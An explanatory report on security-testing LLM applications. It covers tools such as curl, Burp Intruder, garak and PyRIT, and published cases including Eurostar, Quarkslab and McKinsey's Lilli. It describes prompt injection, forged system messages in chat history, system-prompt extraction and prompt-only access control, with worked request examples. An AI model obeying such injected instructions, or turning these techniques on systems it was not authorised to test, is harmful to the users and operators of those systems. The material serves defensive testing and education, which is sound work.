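# Human testers and automated tools in LLM security testing: how the work is divided

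## What is being tested in an LLM application, and by whom?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to follow the words so far. An LLM application, such as a customer-service chatbot or a coding assistant, is ordinary software with an LLM as one of its parts. The other parts are a web page, a server that receives requests, stored data and often tools, which are functions in the application's code that the model can call.

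Companies pay security testers to attack LLM applications before real attackers do. The testers usually carry out a penetration test, an authorised, time-limited attempt to find and demonstrate security flaws within an agreed scope. According to the *penetration testing* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary, most such tests look for combinations of flaws that together give more access than any single one. In an LLM application, those combinations often involve both the model and the software around it.

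### One message through a shop's assistant

An online shop, invented for this example, has a support assistant on its website. Customers log in and type into a chat window. The assistant can search the shop's help pages, some of which end with customer comments. It also has two tools, lookup_order, which fetches an order's details, and issue_refund, which sends money back. A customer called Dana writes that the kettle in order 1042 arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

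Dana's **browser** holds a session cookie, a small token that proves Dana has logged in. It sends the message in a request to the chat endpoint, the server address that accepts chat messages. Dana controls the browser, so an attacker in Dana's place can skip any check that runs only there. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes a subtler version of this weakness in the train operator's chatbot. The browser sent the whole conversation back on every turn, but the server checked the signature on only the latest message. Ross Donald of the firm Pen Test Partners could therefore rewrite the earlier messages and put a harmless one at the end, and the model responded as if the history were genuine.

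The endpoint belongs to the shop's **API**, the interface through which programs send requests to the server. The API has to check who is making a request and what that person may see. If the shop stores each chat under a number and returns chat 5001 to anyone who requests it, Dana can read a stranger's conversation. If the API doesn't limit the number of messages, an attacker can run up the shop's bill, because every reply costs money.

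Next the shop's **application code** assembles the text that the model will read. The text starts with the **system prompt**, standing instructions that Dana never sees, which tell the model to be polite, answer questions about orders, and refund only damaged goods. The model may reveal any of these instructions in a reply. Donald got the Eurostar chatbot to reveal its system prompt and the name of the underlying model. Such a leak is a nuisance if the prompt contains only instructions about politeness, but much more serious if it contains a password.

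The **retrieved text** comes next. The search finds an article on damaged goods and the comments underneath, so anyone who can post a comment can add text to the model's input. The search might also return a page meant for staff if it isn't restricted to pages customers may read.

The **model** receives all this as one long text and continues it. In this example, the continuation is a request to call `lookup_order` and then `issue_refund` for order 1042. The model may misread the policy or follow an instruction that the shop never gave.

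The application's code then carries out the **tool call**, and a mistake here can be the shop's most expensive. If issue_refund itself checks that the order is Dana's and hasn't already been refunded, a wrong call by the model can do limited damage. If the only safeguard is a sentence telling the model who may have a refund, an attacker just has to persuade the model to issue one. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* describes a demonstration chatbot with this defect. Ordinary users were meant to have only a weather tool, while administrators could also fetch documents and send email, but the program enforced this rule just by telling the model each user's role. Automated test prompts, including one from a supposed new procurement employee who needed a price list, got past it roughly 13% of the time. The percentages are consistent with a run of just fifteen prompts, so they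 show that the attack can work but don't reliably measure how often.

Last, Dana's browser displays the **rendered reply** as part of the page. If the model's text contains a script and the page does not neutralise it, the browser will run the script, which web testers call cross-site scripting. Researchers could steal session cookies by combining prompt injection with a flaw of this type in Lenovo's support chatbot, according to OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025).

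The security firm Quarkslab found several of these flaws together on a client's live system, which it later rebuilt as a mock medical assistant to publish the case. Two of the three flaws had nothing to do with language models. The session cookie lacked the setting that hides it from scripts, and the server never checked whether the person opening a conversation owned it. The third flaw was that the page rendered whatever the model wrote, including scripts. An attacker could therefore get the model to write a script into the attacker's own chat, send the chat's address to an administrator, and collect the administrator's cookie when the administrator opened the link. The cookie gave the attacker control of the whole platform.

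mldangelo, a developer of the testing tool Promptfoo, disputed that the Eurostar findings were vulnerabilities, arguing that a security finding needs a crossed boundary and a demonstrated impact, and that the Eurostar report showed neither. That description of the report seems right, since Donald acknowledged that the injection exposed no other customer's data and did not carry out the full attack on a second user. But the Quarkslab case began with much the same flaws, unsafe rendering and careless handling of conversation identifiers, and ended in a takeover. So the objection is a stronger argument against overstating what a test proved than against fixing the flaw.

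### Injection, jailbreaks and the two kinds of red teaming

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text, as Dana would by posing as a manager who has just changed the refund policy. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in something the model will read later, such as a comment under the article on damaged goods. Dana may then be the victim, despite typing nothing unusual. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

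A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. Sources disagree on how jailbreaks relate to injection. The security nonprofit OWASP counts them as a subset of direct injection, according to a guide to its list of risks by Respan (2026), a vendor of testing tools. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called the same classification a mistake when an earlier NIST taxonomy used it. The current edition, NIST (2025), puts both under a wider heading, "direct prompting attacks". The distinction matters because it affects who should fix the problem. If Dana talks the assistant into writing something vile, much of the remedy lies with whoever trained the model, but the shop is responsible for preventing a fraudulent refund.

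Red teaming is adversarial testing of a model or system by people or tools acting as attackers. Security firms have traditionally used the term more narrowly. 7ASecurity's *How to Choose Between AI Red Teaming and an AI Security Assessment* (2026) reserves it for a simulated targeted attack that tests whether the defenders notice and respond, and uses "penetration testing" for the search for every possible vulnerability. Usage around LLMs is looser. NVISO distinguishes security red teaming, which looks for ways to break the system, such as missing access checks or prompt injection, from content red teaming, which tries to make the model produce harmful, biased or otherwise unwanted text.

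In the shop, a refund on a stranger's order is a security failure, and an abusive poem about a rival shop is a content failure. One prompt might cause both, but they need different evidence: the refund appears in the payment records, while someone has to read the poem and judge it. *Getting Started Using LLMs in Application Testing With an MVP* (Walton, 2025), written from a web tester's perspective, sets brand and social harms aside as a separate scope that needs its own classifiers and scoring tools. NIST's list of attackers' goals similarly separates misuse of the model from attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. This report is about security testing, but much of the published research measures content failures, so its numbers need care when applied to security.

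### Why an LLM is awkward to test

A web application that rejects a tester's request for another customer's order will usually reject the same request again. An LLM application normally picks each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can fail nine times and work the tenth. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often models respond differently to the same harmful request. Four small open models each answered 876 requests 20 times, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draw). Another model marked each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests got different marks on different runs. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word, 5 to 12% did. Larsen attributes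 these remaining differences to inconsistent marking and, probably, to rounding differences in the graphics chips. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, the mark for a single answer drawn from any of the temperatures matched the majority mark 92.5% of the time.

These figures are a poor guide to how often the shop's assistant would give away a refund. The tests used blunt requests for harmful content, the models had no application around them, and a change from refusal to partial answer counted as much as a change to full compliance. In a closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, responses to requests for copyrighted text varied far more than any others, while responses to requests about self-harm hardly varied. But randomness also affects a model's responses inside an application, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that an attack does not work, as NVISO also warns. The number of attempts needed depends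 on the chance that each one succeeds.

The model also has no firm boundary between instructions and data. Older technology has had this problem too. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a person could operate the switch by whistling into the handset. Schneier (2024) recounts in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* that moving the signals to a separate channel fixed this. In databases, the same problem allowed SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the command in advance and treating whatever the user typed as a value.

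An LLM has no equivalent, because the system prompt, Dana's message and the comment under the help page all reach it as one run of tokens (word fragments), from which it predicts the next one. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant with its own powers that an outsider can always trick into misusing them. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to give less weight to instructions inside data, or by marking the data off. Blocking known phrases helps little, because an attacker can keep rewording the attack. David C's main advice is to use ordinary code to restrict what the system can do.

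For a tester, this divides the shop's assistant into two parts. The ownership check inside `issue_refund` is code, and a tester can establish fairly conclusively whether it holds. The model's behavior is a matter of likelihood, and an attacker can nearly always get it to request a wrongful refund eventually. A sensible tester therefore assumes that an injection will eventually succeed and works out what the attacker would gain.

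Practitioners regard prompt injection as the leading risk, and it heads the 2026 edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which OWASP (2026) published in August. The ranking is mostly based on opinion. Respan reports that a community vote made up three quarters of the weight and a set of 6,639 classified incidents the rest. By incident count alone, prompt injection would have missed the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach the public databases. That is plausible, but the same numbers would also be consistent with experts overrating the risk. Excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its job needs, rose from sixth place to third, with votes and incidents in agreement. Improper output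 handling, the flaw that started the Quarkslab takeover, dropped from fifth to tenth, so a tester who worked down the list in order would reach it last.

### Who does the testing

Four kinds of tester now do this work. A person writes prompts by hand, reads the replies and adjusts their approach. A fixed program, such as a web scanner or a script with a stored list of prompts, sends prewritten inputs and checks the responses against set rules. A model-driven tool uses one language model to write attacks and usually another, the grader, to assess the replies. A testing agent is an AI system that receives a goal and a scope from a person, then plans and carries out the steps itself.

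In practice, the work of human testers and automated tools overlaps. Walton wrote a small extension that puts a language model inside Burp Suite, a standard program for web testing, so that the model rewrites each attempt based on the last reply. At Quarkslab, a tool called Spikee sent a ready-made set of prompts to the client's assistant. Reading through the results, the testers noticed that the chat window would display an image on request. They wondered what else it would display, and went on to find the cookie and the missing ownership check.

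The main argument for automating as much testing as possible is that human testers are expensive. In their survey of red-teaming methods, *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) credit human experts with creative attacks but note that the cost limits how many cases they can cover, and that crowds of paid contributors tend to rely on templates. Automated tools also make mistakes. In the NVISO demonstration, the automated grader missed one of the two successful attacks, and a person caught the error on review.

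Testing the shop's assistant involves at least four jobs: choosing what to attack, generating the attempts, judging whether each one worked, and deciding which results matter. The same tester doesn't have to do them all. Which jobs should go to a person, and which to a fixed program, a model-driven tool or an agent?

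## What do curl, Postman and an intercepting proxy contribute?

Every tester, human or automated, needs to send messages to the shop's assistant and read its replies, which curl, Postman and intercepting proxies make possible. Web testers used all three long before LLM applications existed, and the tools still work because a chat message is an ordinary web request.

### A chat message as a request

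When Dana presses Send, the browser sends the server a request over HTTP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. curl, a free command-line program, can send the same request without a browser:

```
curl -i 'https://shop.example/api/chat' \
  -H 'Content-Type: application/json' \
  -H 'Cookie: session=DANA-SESSION' \
  --data '{"chat_id": 5002, "message": "The kettle in order 1042 arrived cracked. Can I have a refund?"}'
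```

The address is the shop's chat endpoint, and `-i` makes curl print the response's status code and headers as well as its text. Each `-H` adds a header, a labelled line about the request. One marks the body as JSON, a text format made of named fields. The other carries the session cookie, with DANA-SESSION standing in for the real value. `--data` supplies the body and makes this a POST request, the type browsers use to submit data. The body contains Dana's conversation number and the message. Each backslash continues the command on the next line. If the request succeeds, the server returns status code 200 and the assistant's answer in a field such as `reply`.

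*LLM Security for Pentesters*, by jusot99, includes a simple practice target of about two dozen lines of code. The program takes the message field from a request like this one, places it after a system prompt, sends both to a model and returns the model's text. A real shop's program also has logins, stored chats and tools.

Testers rarely type such a command from scratch. Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari can all copy a request from their developer tools as a finished curl command. According to *Copy as curl* in Everything curl, the copy contains the cookies as they were at that moment, so the command stops working when the session ends.

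### Editing the request by hand

The tester now changes one part of the request at a time. Patel (2026), who heads the testing firm Redfox Cybersecurity, recommends checking the API this way before attacking the model, because a "meaningful fraction" of findings have nothing to do with the model. Patel gives no figure, and the firm sells such tests, but the Quarkslab case fits the claim.

Changing `chat_id` from 5002 to 5001 while keeping Dana's cookie tests whether the server checks who owns a conversation. The server should refuse the request. A careful tester creates both accounts so a successful test doesn't expose a real customer's messages.

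Order numbers are harder to test. If the request has its own field for the order, changing that field tests the shop's code directly. If the order number appears only in the message, the tester has to ask the assistant about someone else's order. A refusal could then mean that `lookup_order` rejected the request, or that the model didn't call it this time but might on the next attempt. Some APIs list the model's tool calls in the response, and Patel advises reading that list as well as the text, because the assistant can write a polite refusal while the application carries out the call. The list shows only what the model tried to do, so the tester has to check the shop's payment records to see whether it paid a refund.

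Deleting the cookie tests whether the server requires a login. Sending the old cookie after logging out tests whether logging out ended the session. Patel uses a short loop that requests a series of addresses without a key, including internal and debugging ones, and prints each status code. The loop sends GET requests, the type that browsers use to fetch pages. A chat endpoint that accepts only POST may reject a GET request because of its type, before checking for a key, so a rejection there doesn't show that the endpoint is protected. Patel also tests whether a key meant for chat works on more privileged functions, such as starting a training job.

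Many chat APIs accept a list of messages, each labelled with a role: `system` for the developer's instructions, `user` for the customer, and `assistant` for the model's earlier replies. If Dana's browser sends such a list, the tester can add a system message or invent an earlier reply in which the assistant agreed to the refund. This is close to what Donald did to the Eurostar chatbot. To try this harmlessly, the tester can forge a system message asking the model to end every reply with an unusual word. If the word appears, the server passed the forged message on to the model. To find out whether the `system` label gave the request extra weight, the tester can send the same sentence as an ordinary customer message and compare how often each version works.

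Some requests also specify the model or list the tools it may use. The tester can substitute a more expensive model, or add `issue_refund` to a list that lacks it, and see whether the server ignores the change. Patel applies the same idea to retrieval. If the request specifies which document collection to search, the tester changes it, which in the shop might bring up the pages meant for staff.

The remaining edits concern cost. To test for a limit on input size, Patel sends about 100,000 words of filler. To test for a rate limit, Patel sends 50 requests with one key, up to 25 at a time, each asking for a 4,000-word essay, and counts the status codes. A server with a rate limit should start returning 429, the code for too many requests. If it never does, it may still have a higher limit. The client pays for the essays, so the tester should agree on the volume with them beforehand.

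### What each tool is for

curl suits a single request that someone else has to repeat. The tester can paste the command and the response into a report, with the live cookie removed, and the shop's developer can run it again after the repair. For a missing ownership check this is nearly ideal evidence. For a prompt injection it is weaker, because the developer may run the same command and get a refusal. Patel therefore advises reporting how often the attack worked, along with the exact prompts.

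Postman is a program for building API requests and saving them in groups called collections. The requests can contain variables, and an environment is a set of values for those variables. When the tester switches environments, Postman changes all the values together. One environment can hold the cookie and order number of Dana, and another those of a second test customer, Sam. The tester can then make the same requests as each customer and compare the results. A short script can check the outcome, for example when Sam requests Dana's chat:

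```
pm.test("Sam cannot open Dana's chat", function () {
    pm.expect(pm.response.code).to.be.oneOf([403, 404]);
});
```

The test passes if the server answers 403 (forbidden) or 404 (not found). Scripts can also pass data from one request to the next, such as the ID of a new chat, and a script attached to a collection runs after every request in it. Postman can rerun a script on the last response without sending the request again, so a tester checking a refund request, for example, can fix a mistake in the script without issuing a second refund. Postman can also connect to servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to models. A script can read the list of tools and fail the test if a server for customers offers a tool meant for administrators.

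Saved tests can fail when their access tokens expire, and many APIs issue tokens that last only a short time. Postman's *OAuth 2.0 just got easier* describes a feature that fetches a new token before the old one expires, which a plain curl command does not do.

An intercepting proxy is a program that sits between the browser and the server so that a tester can read, change and resend requests. Examples are PortSwigger's Burp Suite and the free program ZAP. The tester uses the shop's chat window normally while the proxy records everything the browser sends, including fields that don't appear on the page.

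Burp's Repeater holds one captured request in a tab, where the tester can edit it, send it, read the response and try again. PortSwigger's *Working with HTTP messages in Burp Repeater* describes a history that lets the tester return to any earlier version. Repeater is useful for testing by hand how an assistant reacts to small changes of wording.

Intruder sends many variations of one request. The tester marks positions in the request and supplies a list of values, called payloads, to insert there. A Sniper attack places every payload in each position in turn, so two positions and 200 payloads make 400 requests, by the rule in PortSwigger's *Burp Intruder attack types*. If the payloads for `chat_id` were the numbers 5000 to 5999, the tester would see which of those conversations Dana can open. Intruder can also serve as a crude prompt fuzzer if the tester supplies a list of attack phrases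 for the message field.

Intruder lists the responses in a table. According to PortSwigger's *Burp Intruder attack settings*, it can flag responses that contain a chosen string, copy part of each response into its own column, or pause when a string appears or goes missing. It can also send the original request first for comparison. NCC Group's *AutoRepeater*, a Burp extension, resends requests with chosen changes and helps the tester spot differences in the responses. It replaces tedious editing and resending when testing access rules. Comparing responses works well for order pages but less well for chat, where two replies to the same message may differ.

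A login session can expire during a long Intruder run. PortSwigger's *Sessions settings* describes rules that check whether the session is still valid and, if it isn't, log in again by replaying a recorded series of requests. Without such a rule, the later results may be login pages. TrustedSec's *Intro to Web App Security Testing* suggests resending the requests affected by expired tokens or rate limits instead of starting over.

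### A language model inside Intruder

A fixed list of phrases can't respond to what the assistant writes, so Geoff Walton of TrustedSec built the Burp extension LLMHaxor to let Intruder do so. When he released it in February 2025, testing frameworks could take hours to connect to a client's application. He wanted to start serious attacks on the first day of an assessment, "not on Day 2" after six hours of scripting and debugging.

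LLMHaxor relies on Ollama, a program that runs language models on the tester's own computer. The tester gives the local model a system prompt stating the goal, plus some text to put before and after each payload. Intruder extracts the target's last reply and passes it to the extension, which wraps it in that text and sends it to the local model. The local model writes the next attempt, and Intruder sends it to the target. The first time, there is no reply to extract, so the tester copies one in by hand. The extension can also repeat the original attempt in each message to the local model, which Walton found kept many models on task.

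Walton published two trials. In one, Llama 3.1 produced cross-site scripting attacks against a training application. Walton was fairly pleased with them but admitted that a basic list of attack strings could do the same job several orders of magnitude faster. In the other, the local model tried a challenge from Prompt Golf, a public prompting game. It hadn't solved the challenge after seven attempts, though Walton thought its prompts were reasonable. Walton kept the number of requests low out of respect for the site's owners, so the trial shows that the loop works but gives very little evidence of how often it would succeed.

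By September 2026 the alternatives had improved a great deal. Walton (2026), in *LLMHaxor Update*, says the tool became obsolete "almost overnight" but is still useful on real assessments. Frameworks such as garak are much easier to connect than before, and Walton highly praises Burp's own AI features for general web testing. But those features cost money and use a model that isn't local. The frameworks need a lot of supporting software, which testers usually install in a virtual machine that they copy for each client.

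That arrangement fails when the client requires all testing to happen on its virtual desktop or a machine it supplies. Either may lack internet access, and the client may forbid sending data to an outside model. LLMHaxor needs only Burp, one Ruby file package and Ollama with a small model such as Granite or Llama 3.2, running on an ordinary processor. These fit in the tester's home folder and need no special permissions. Walton still has to keep sessions alive, obtain access tokens and notice when they expire, as in any web test.

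This is one practitioner's account of their own tool, and Walton doesn't report how many flaws it has found. The point about locked-down machines is still convincing, because a better tool is no use if the tester can't install it. A small model on an ordinary processor will be slow, though, and probably a weaker attacker than a leading model.

The 2025 version was also limited because Intruder is built to handle one response per request, while many chat applications stream the reply in pieces so that the customer can start reading early. Increasingly, they stream it over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open and lets either side send messages at any time. Walton's 2026 version includes an adapter that collects the WebSocket messages and passes them to Intruder as an ordinary HTTP response. To use it, the tester finds the request that opened the WebSocket, changes the start of its address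 to `ws` or `wss`, and points Intruder at the adapter on the tester's own machine. The tester may also need to move some headers.

PortSwigger's *WebSocket Turbo Intruder* describes another extension with a similar adapter. In its example, one outgoing message brings back three incoming ones, and the tester has to write a filter to pick out the relevant one. A chat adapter also has to detect when a reply has finished, because stopping too early may cut off the words that show the attack worked. If it pairs messages incorrectly, the tester will attribute a successful attack to the wrong prompt.

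### Attacks that never reach the model

Walton also warns that a tester who formats messages badly may not be testing the intended layer of the application. Suppose an automated tool inserts a sentence containing quotation marks into the shop's request:

```
{"chat_id": 5002, "message": "Your manager said "refund it" yesterday"}
```

In JSON, the quotation mark before "refund" ends the message. The text after it makes the request invalid, so the server rejects it and the model never receives the prompt. If the tool is searching for a confirmed refund, it finds none and records that the assistant resisted the attack. Two hundred prompts could fail this way, and the results would make the assistant look very well defended. Putting a backslash before each inner quotation mark prevents the error, and most tools can do this automatically if the tester sets them to.

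Other mistakes have the same effect. A request with an expired cookie may return a login page, and one that exceeds a rate limit may return an error message. If the Content-Length header gives the wrong size for the body, the server may process only part of it. Following redirects can also end the session for all later requests, because an application may redirect suspicious requests to its logout page.

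A control message catches most of these problems. Patel starts by asking the target to reply with exactly the word "alive". A tester can send a message like that at the start of a run, at intervals and at the end. Including quotation marks and a line break in the message helps test the formatting too. If the expected word doesn't come back, the tester should find out why before trusting the results around it.

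### From a captured request to a fuzzing target

garak, PyRIT and promptfoo are open-source tools that send attack prompts in bulk. To use one on the shop's assistant, the tester has to specify where to send the request, where to insert the prompt and which part of the response is the reply. A captured request and its response contain all of this. For garak, the shop's definition could look like this:

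```
{
  "rest": {
    "RestGenerator": {
      "name": "shop assistant",
      "uri": "https://shop.example/api/chat",
      "method": "post",
      "headers": {
        "Content-Type": "application/json",
        "Cookie": "session=$KEY"
      },
      "req_template_json_object": {
        "chat_id": 5002,
        "message": "$INPUT"
      },
      "response_json": true,
      "response_json_field": "reply"
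    }
  }
}
```

garak replaces `$INPUT` with each prompt and `$KEY` with Dana's session cookie, which it reads from a setting outside the file. By default it waits 20 seconds for a response and tries again if the server answers 429. If the tester saves the definition as shop.json, the command `garak --target_type rest -G shop.json` starts the run.

The definition works, but it sends every prompt to chat 5002. If the server stores conversation history, hundreds of attacks will end up in one chat and each reply will depend on the earlier messages. Each test needs a new conversation, and an attack that takes several turns needs to stay in the same one. promptfoo can do both, by generating an identifier for each test or by reading one from the server's response and sending it back on the next turn. PyRIT's basic HTTP connection doesn't manage conversation history, according to Microsoft's *Prompt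 Targets*.

In promptfoo, the tester can paste in the captured request almost unchanged, replacing the message with `{{prompt}}`. The `transformResponse` setting extracts the reply and can join the pieces of a streamed one. By default, promptfoo accepts every status code, according to its *HTTP/HTTPS API* documentation, so an error page can be mistaken for a reply from the model. The tester can restrict it to codes from 200 to 299, but this won't catch a login page, which normally arrives with code 200.

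PyRIT, from Microsoft, also takes a raw request from Burp or the browser, with `{PROMPT}` as the placeholder. The tester adds a function that finds the reply and a converter that makes each prompt safe to put inside JSON. *Source code for pyrit.prompt_target.http_target.http_target* shows several ways a tester could test the wrong thing without noticing. If the placeholder is missing, PyRIT sends the original request unchanged every time. If the finished body isn't valid JSON, PyRIT sends it anyway as plain text. It also follows redirects automatically and converts the URL path to lower case, which could break a conversation identifier that contains capitals.

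Even a request field that the tester doesn't change can distort the results. The request in Microsoft's *HTTP Target* limits replies to 50 tokens. In one example, the target's last reply breaks off after a few sympathetic sentences, before any instructions appear. The grader marks the attack as a success, although it notes that the response "does not yet provide explicit instructions". With a higher limit, the tester would at least have seen how the reply continued.

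A tester can catch such errors by running the fuzzing tool itself through a proxy, as Selvi (2025) does in *Proxying PyRIT for fun and profit*. The proxy showed three requests for each turn of the attack: one asking the attacking model to write the prompt, one to the target, and one asking the attacking model whether the goal had been met. Selvi found that double quotes in a model's response broke the JSON of later requests, and fixed this by having PyRIT replace them. The proxy can also cause errors if it times out on a slow reply, so the tester may need to raise its time limit.

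Selvi advises testers never to automate a task they couldn't do by hand or don't understand, because they won't notice when the tool fails. Applying this rule to every prompt a tool might invent would remove much of the benefit of automation. The rule is sound for the connection to the target, though, and testers can easily follow it by sending one message successfully with curl or Repeater.

### Where string matching runs out

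Intruder's flags and Postman's scripts can check whether a response contains certain text, but not what the response means. A search for "refund" matches both "I have issued your refund" and "I can't issue a refund". Patel's sample script for prompt injection reports a hit whenever the reply contains "system prompt" or "you are", so it would count "I can't reveal my system prompt" and even "You are welcome". It would probably miss a system prompt leaked in Spanish.

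Matching works better when the tester chooses the string in advance. PortSwigger's *AI Prompt Fuzzer*, a Burp extension, pairs each attack with a phrase that the model should repeat if it obeys. A refusal might also contain the phrase, so the tester can require it to appear more than once. Later versions can also have Burp's AI review the responses.

A unique phrase can show only that the model followed an instruction. The assistant might write "Refund issued: KETTLE-7731", as the attacker asked, without calling `issue_refund`.

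## What do traditional web scanners find, and what do they miss?

A web scanner crawls a site, sends it known attack strings and looks for responses that suggest a flaw. Burp Suite's paid editions include one, as does ZAP, which is free. Many ordinary web flaws produce a sign that a program can recognise without understanding the page. But a scanner, like Intruder's flags, depends on matching, which works poorly on a chatbot's prose.

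### Crawl, insert, match

PortSwigger's *Burp Scanner* first crawls a site, following links, submitting forms and logging in where necessary to build a map of it. It then audits the site by testing what the crawl found.

PortSwigger's *Auditing* describes the three parts of the audit. Passive checks examine normal traffic without sending anything extra. For active checks, which alter requests, the scanner finds the insertion points in each request, which are pieces of data the server might process, such as a form field, a cookie or a value inside JSON. It tries its attack strings in one insertion point at a time, encoding them to suit the format so that a quotation mark, for example, doesn't break the JSON. The third part examines the JavaScript that the site sends to browsers. The scanner traces whether data an attacker controls could reach a dangerous function, then runs the page in a hidden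 browser to see if it does.

*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system. Its login form sends the user's ward as a number. A scanner can replace the number with a short script that would open an alert box. If the script appears unchanged in the next page, that page probably has a cross-site scripting flaw.

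Scanners can detect other flaws just as mechanically. A quotation mark that triggers a database error suggests SQL injection, and an old version number in a response can reveal a component with published flaws. Sometimes an attack works but the response doesn't show it. To catch these cases, the scanner includes in the attack string the address of a server that its maker controls. If the shop's server contacts that address, the attack got through. PortSwigger calls this out-of-band testing and runs a service for it, Burp Collaborator.

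After an automated crawl, Burp's scanner maintains its session without the rules that Intruder needs. It finds the shortest series of requests that reproduces a valid session, returns to the last checkpoint if the session ends, and retries requests that timed out. The most intrusive checks can permanently destroy data, so a tester should run them on a copy of the shop.

### A scan of the shop

This method can test much of the shop without involving the model. A passive check can detect that the session cookie lacks the setting that hides it from scripts, one of the flaws at Quarkslab. Active checks can test the login form for SQL injection and the API for error messages that reveal too much. They can also find out whether the comment form under the help pages accepts a script that the page then runs for the next visitor.

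Scanners have a harder time detecting when a user receives someone else's data. Suppose a scanner, logged in as Dana, requests chat 5001 and receives a stranger's conversation. The response has status code 200 and nothing in it indicates that Dana shouldn't have it, so the scanner needs a second account for comparison or a rule about who owns each chat. PortSwigger acknowledges in *Burp AI capabilities* that access-control testing has been difficult to automate reliably, and advertises an AI feature that filters out false alarms. Business rules cause the same problem. A second refund for the same kettle looks like the first unless someone has given the scanner a rule that customers get only one.

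### Scanners against people before LLMs

Two studies, both co-authored by Laurie Williams, compared scanners with manual testing on medical records systems. Austin and Williams tested OpenEMR and Tolven in 2011. Austin, Holmgreen and Williams added a third system, which their scanner couldn't test, in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (2013). Elder and colleagues repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, which has almost four million lines of code.

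Both groups used four methods. In scripted manual testing, a person writes test cases in advance and works through them, while in exploratory testing the person improvises. The other two were static analysis, in which a program searches the source code for risky patterns, and web scanning. The table uses the figures Elder and colleagues give for both studies.

| | Scripted manual | Exploratory manual | Web scanner | Static analysis |
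|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found, OpenEMR | 63 | 12 | 710 | 1,321 |
| Flaws found, Tolven | 36 | 0 | 22 | 50 |
| Flaws found, OpenMRS | 37 | 185 | 23 | 823 |
| Flaws per hour, OpenEMR | 0.55 | 0.40 | 71.00 | 32.40 |
| Flaws per hour, Tolven | 0.94 | 0.00 | 22.00 | 2.78 |
| Flaws per hour, OpenMRS | 0.69 | 2.22 | 0.55 | 1.17 |

The scanner was by far the fastest method in the older study but the slowest in the newer one. Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies counted flaws. The two scanners' 787 correct alerts on OpenMRS came from just 23 distinct flaws. Elder and colleagues suspect that the older study counted each alert as a flaw, though they couldn't confirm it. If so, its count of 710 on OpenEMR is similar to the 787 alerts on OpenMRS. Austin, Holmgreen and Williams also counted only the time spent reviewing possible flaws, not the time spent setting up the tools.

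The exploratory figures need a correction in the other direction. For OpenEMR, six people explored for a combined 30 hours. For OpenMRS, 62 students each spent three hours, and the rate of 2.22 flaws per hour counts a flaw again for each student who found it. Together they found 185 distinct flaws in 186 hours, or about one per hour. That is still a higher rate than the scanners achieved. Most of the students had little security experience, but they had spent a term studying the application.

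The false alarm rate varied widely between scanners. ZAP raised 550 alerts, of which 28 were wrong, compared with 2,597 of 2,862 from a commercial scanner that couldn't be named in the study. A single rule, for path traversal (tricking a server into opening files outside the permitted folder), caused 2,484 of those false alarms, so a tester could have removed most of them by switching it off.

The students did better even at injection, which scanners are supposed to be good at, finding 119 flaws to the scanners' 11. They also found 15 access-control flaws, while the scanners found one. Elder and colleagues accept that the scanners might have found more with more sample requests to work from. Still, 13 of the 23 flaws the scanners found were missed by every other method. The two studies agree that no method replaces the others, but they disagree about speed. Neither study tested an application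 with a language model in it.

### Ordinary flaws in AI products

Those older flaws still matter because companies build AI products from the same components as other software. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes one such flaw that Microsoft's AI red team found in a video-processing application. The application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video.

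The flaw allowed server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send requests to places the attacker can't reach. The team first scanned the services that the application used. They then made and uploaded a malicious m3u8 file, a playlist that lists where to fetch each piece of a video, and watched the API's responses for details of internal systems. The flaw could have let an attacker gain higher privileges. The product's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access.

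The attack did not require manipulating a model. An inventory of software versions could have flagged the outdated FFmpeg, although demonstrating the harm took a specially made file. A tester who only sent prompts to the application would have missed the vulnerability.

Scanners reportedly missed a more serious flaw in Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant. The startup CodeWall ran its testing agent against Lilli in February 2026. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 API endpoints, 22 of which required no login. One of the 22 saved users' searches to a database.

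That endpoint handled the values in each request safely, but copied the names of the JSON fields directly into the SQL command. In the shop's request, the text Dana typed as the `message` would be harmless, but an attacker could add to the command by changing the field name `message` itself. The database's error messages repeated the field names, which revealed the flaw. The agent used the errors from fifteen attempts to work out the structure of the command, and then began to receive live data.

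ZAP did not find the flaw when CodeWall tried it, and McKinsey's own scanners had missed it for over two years. CodeWall doesn't say how it configured ZAP, but a scanner that inserts attack strings only into values would miss this flaw no matter how many it tried. The error that revealed the flaw was easy to detect mechanically, but a tool would have seen it only by changing the right part of the request. Human testers seem to have missed the flaw too, since CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that outside penetration testers had not caught it.

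Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, and CodeWall says it had write access to it. An attacker with that access could have changed the assistant's instructions for every McKinsey employee without using prompt injection.

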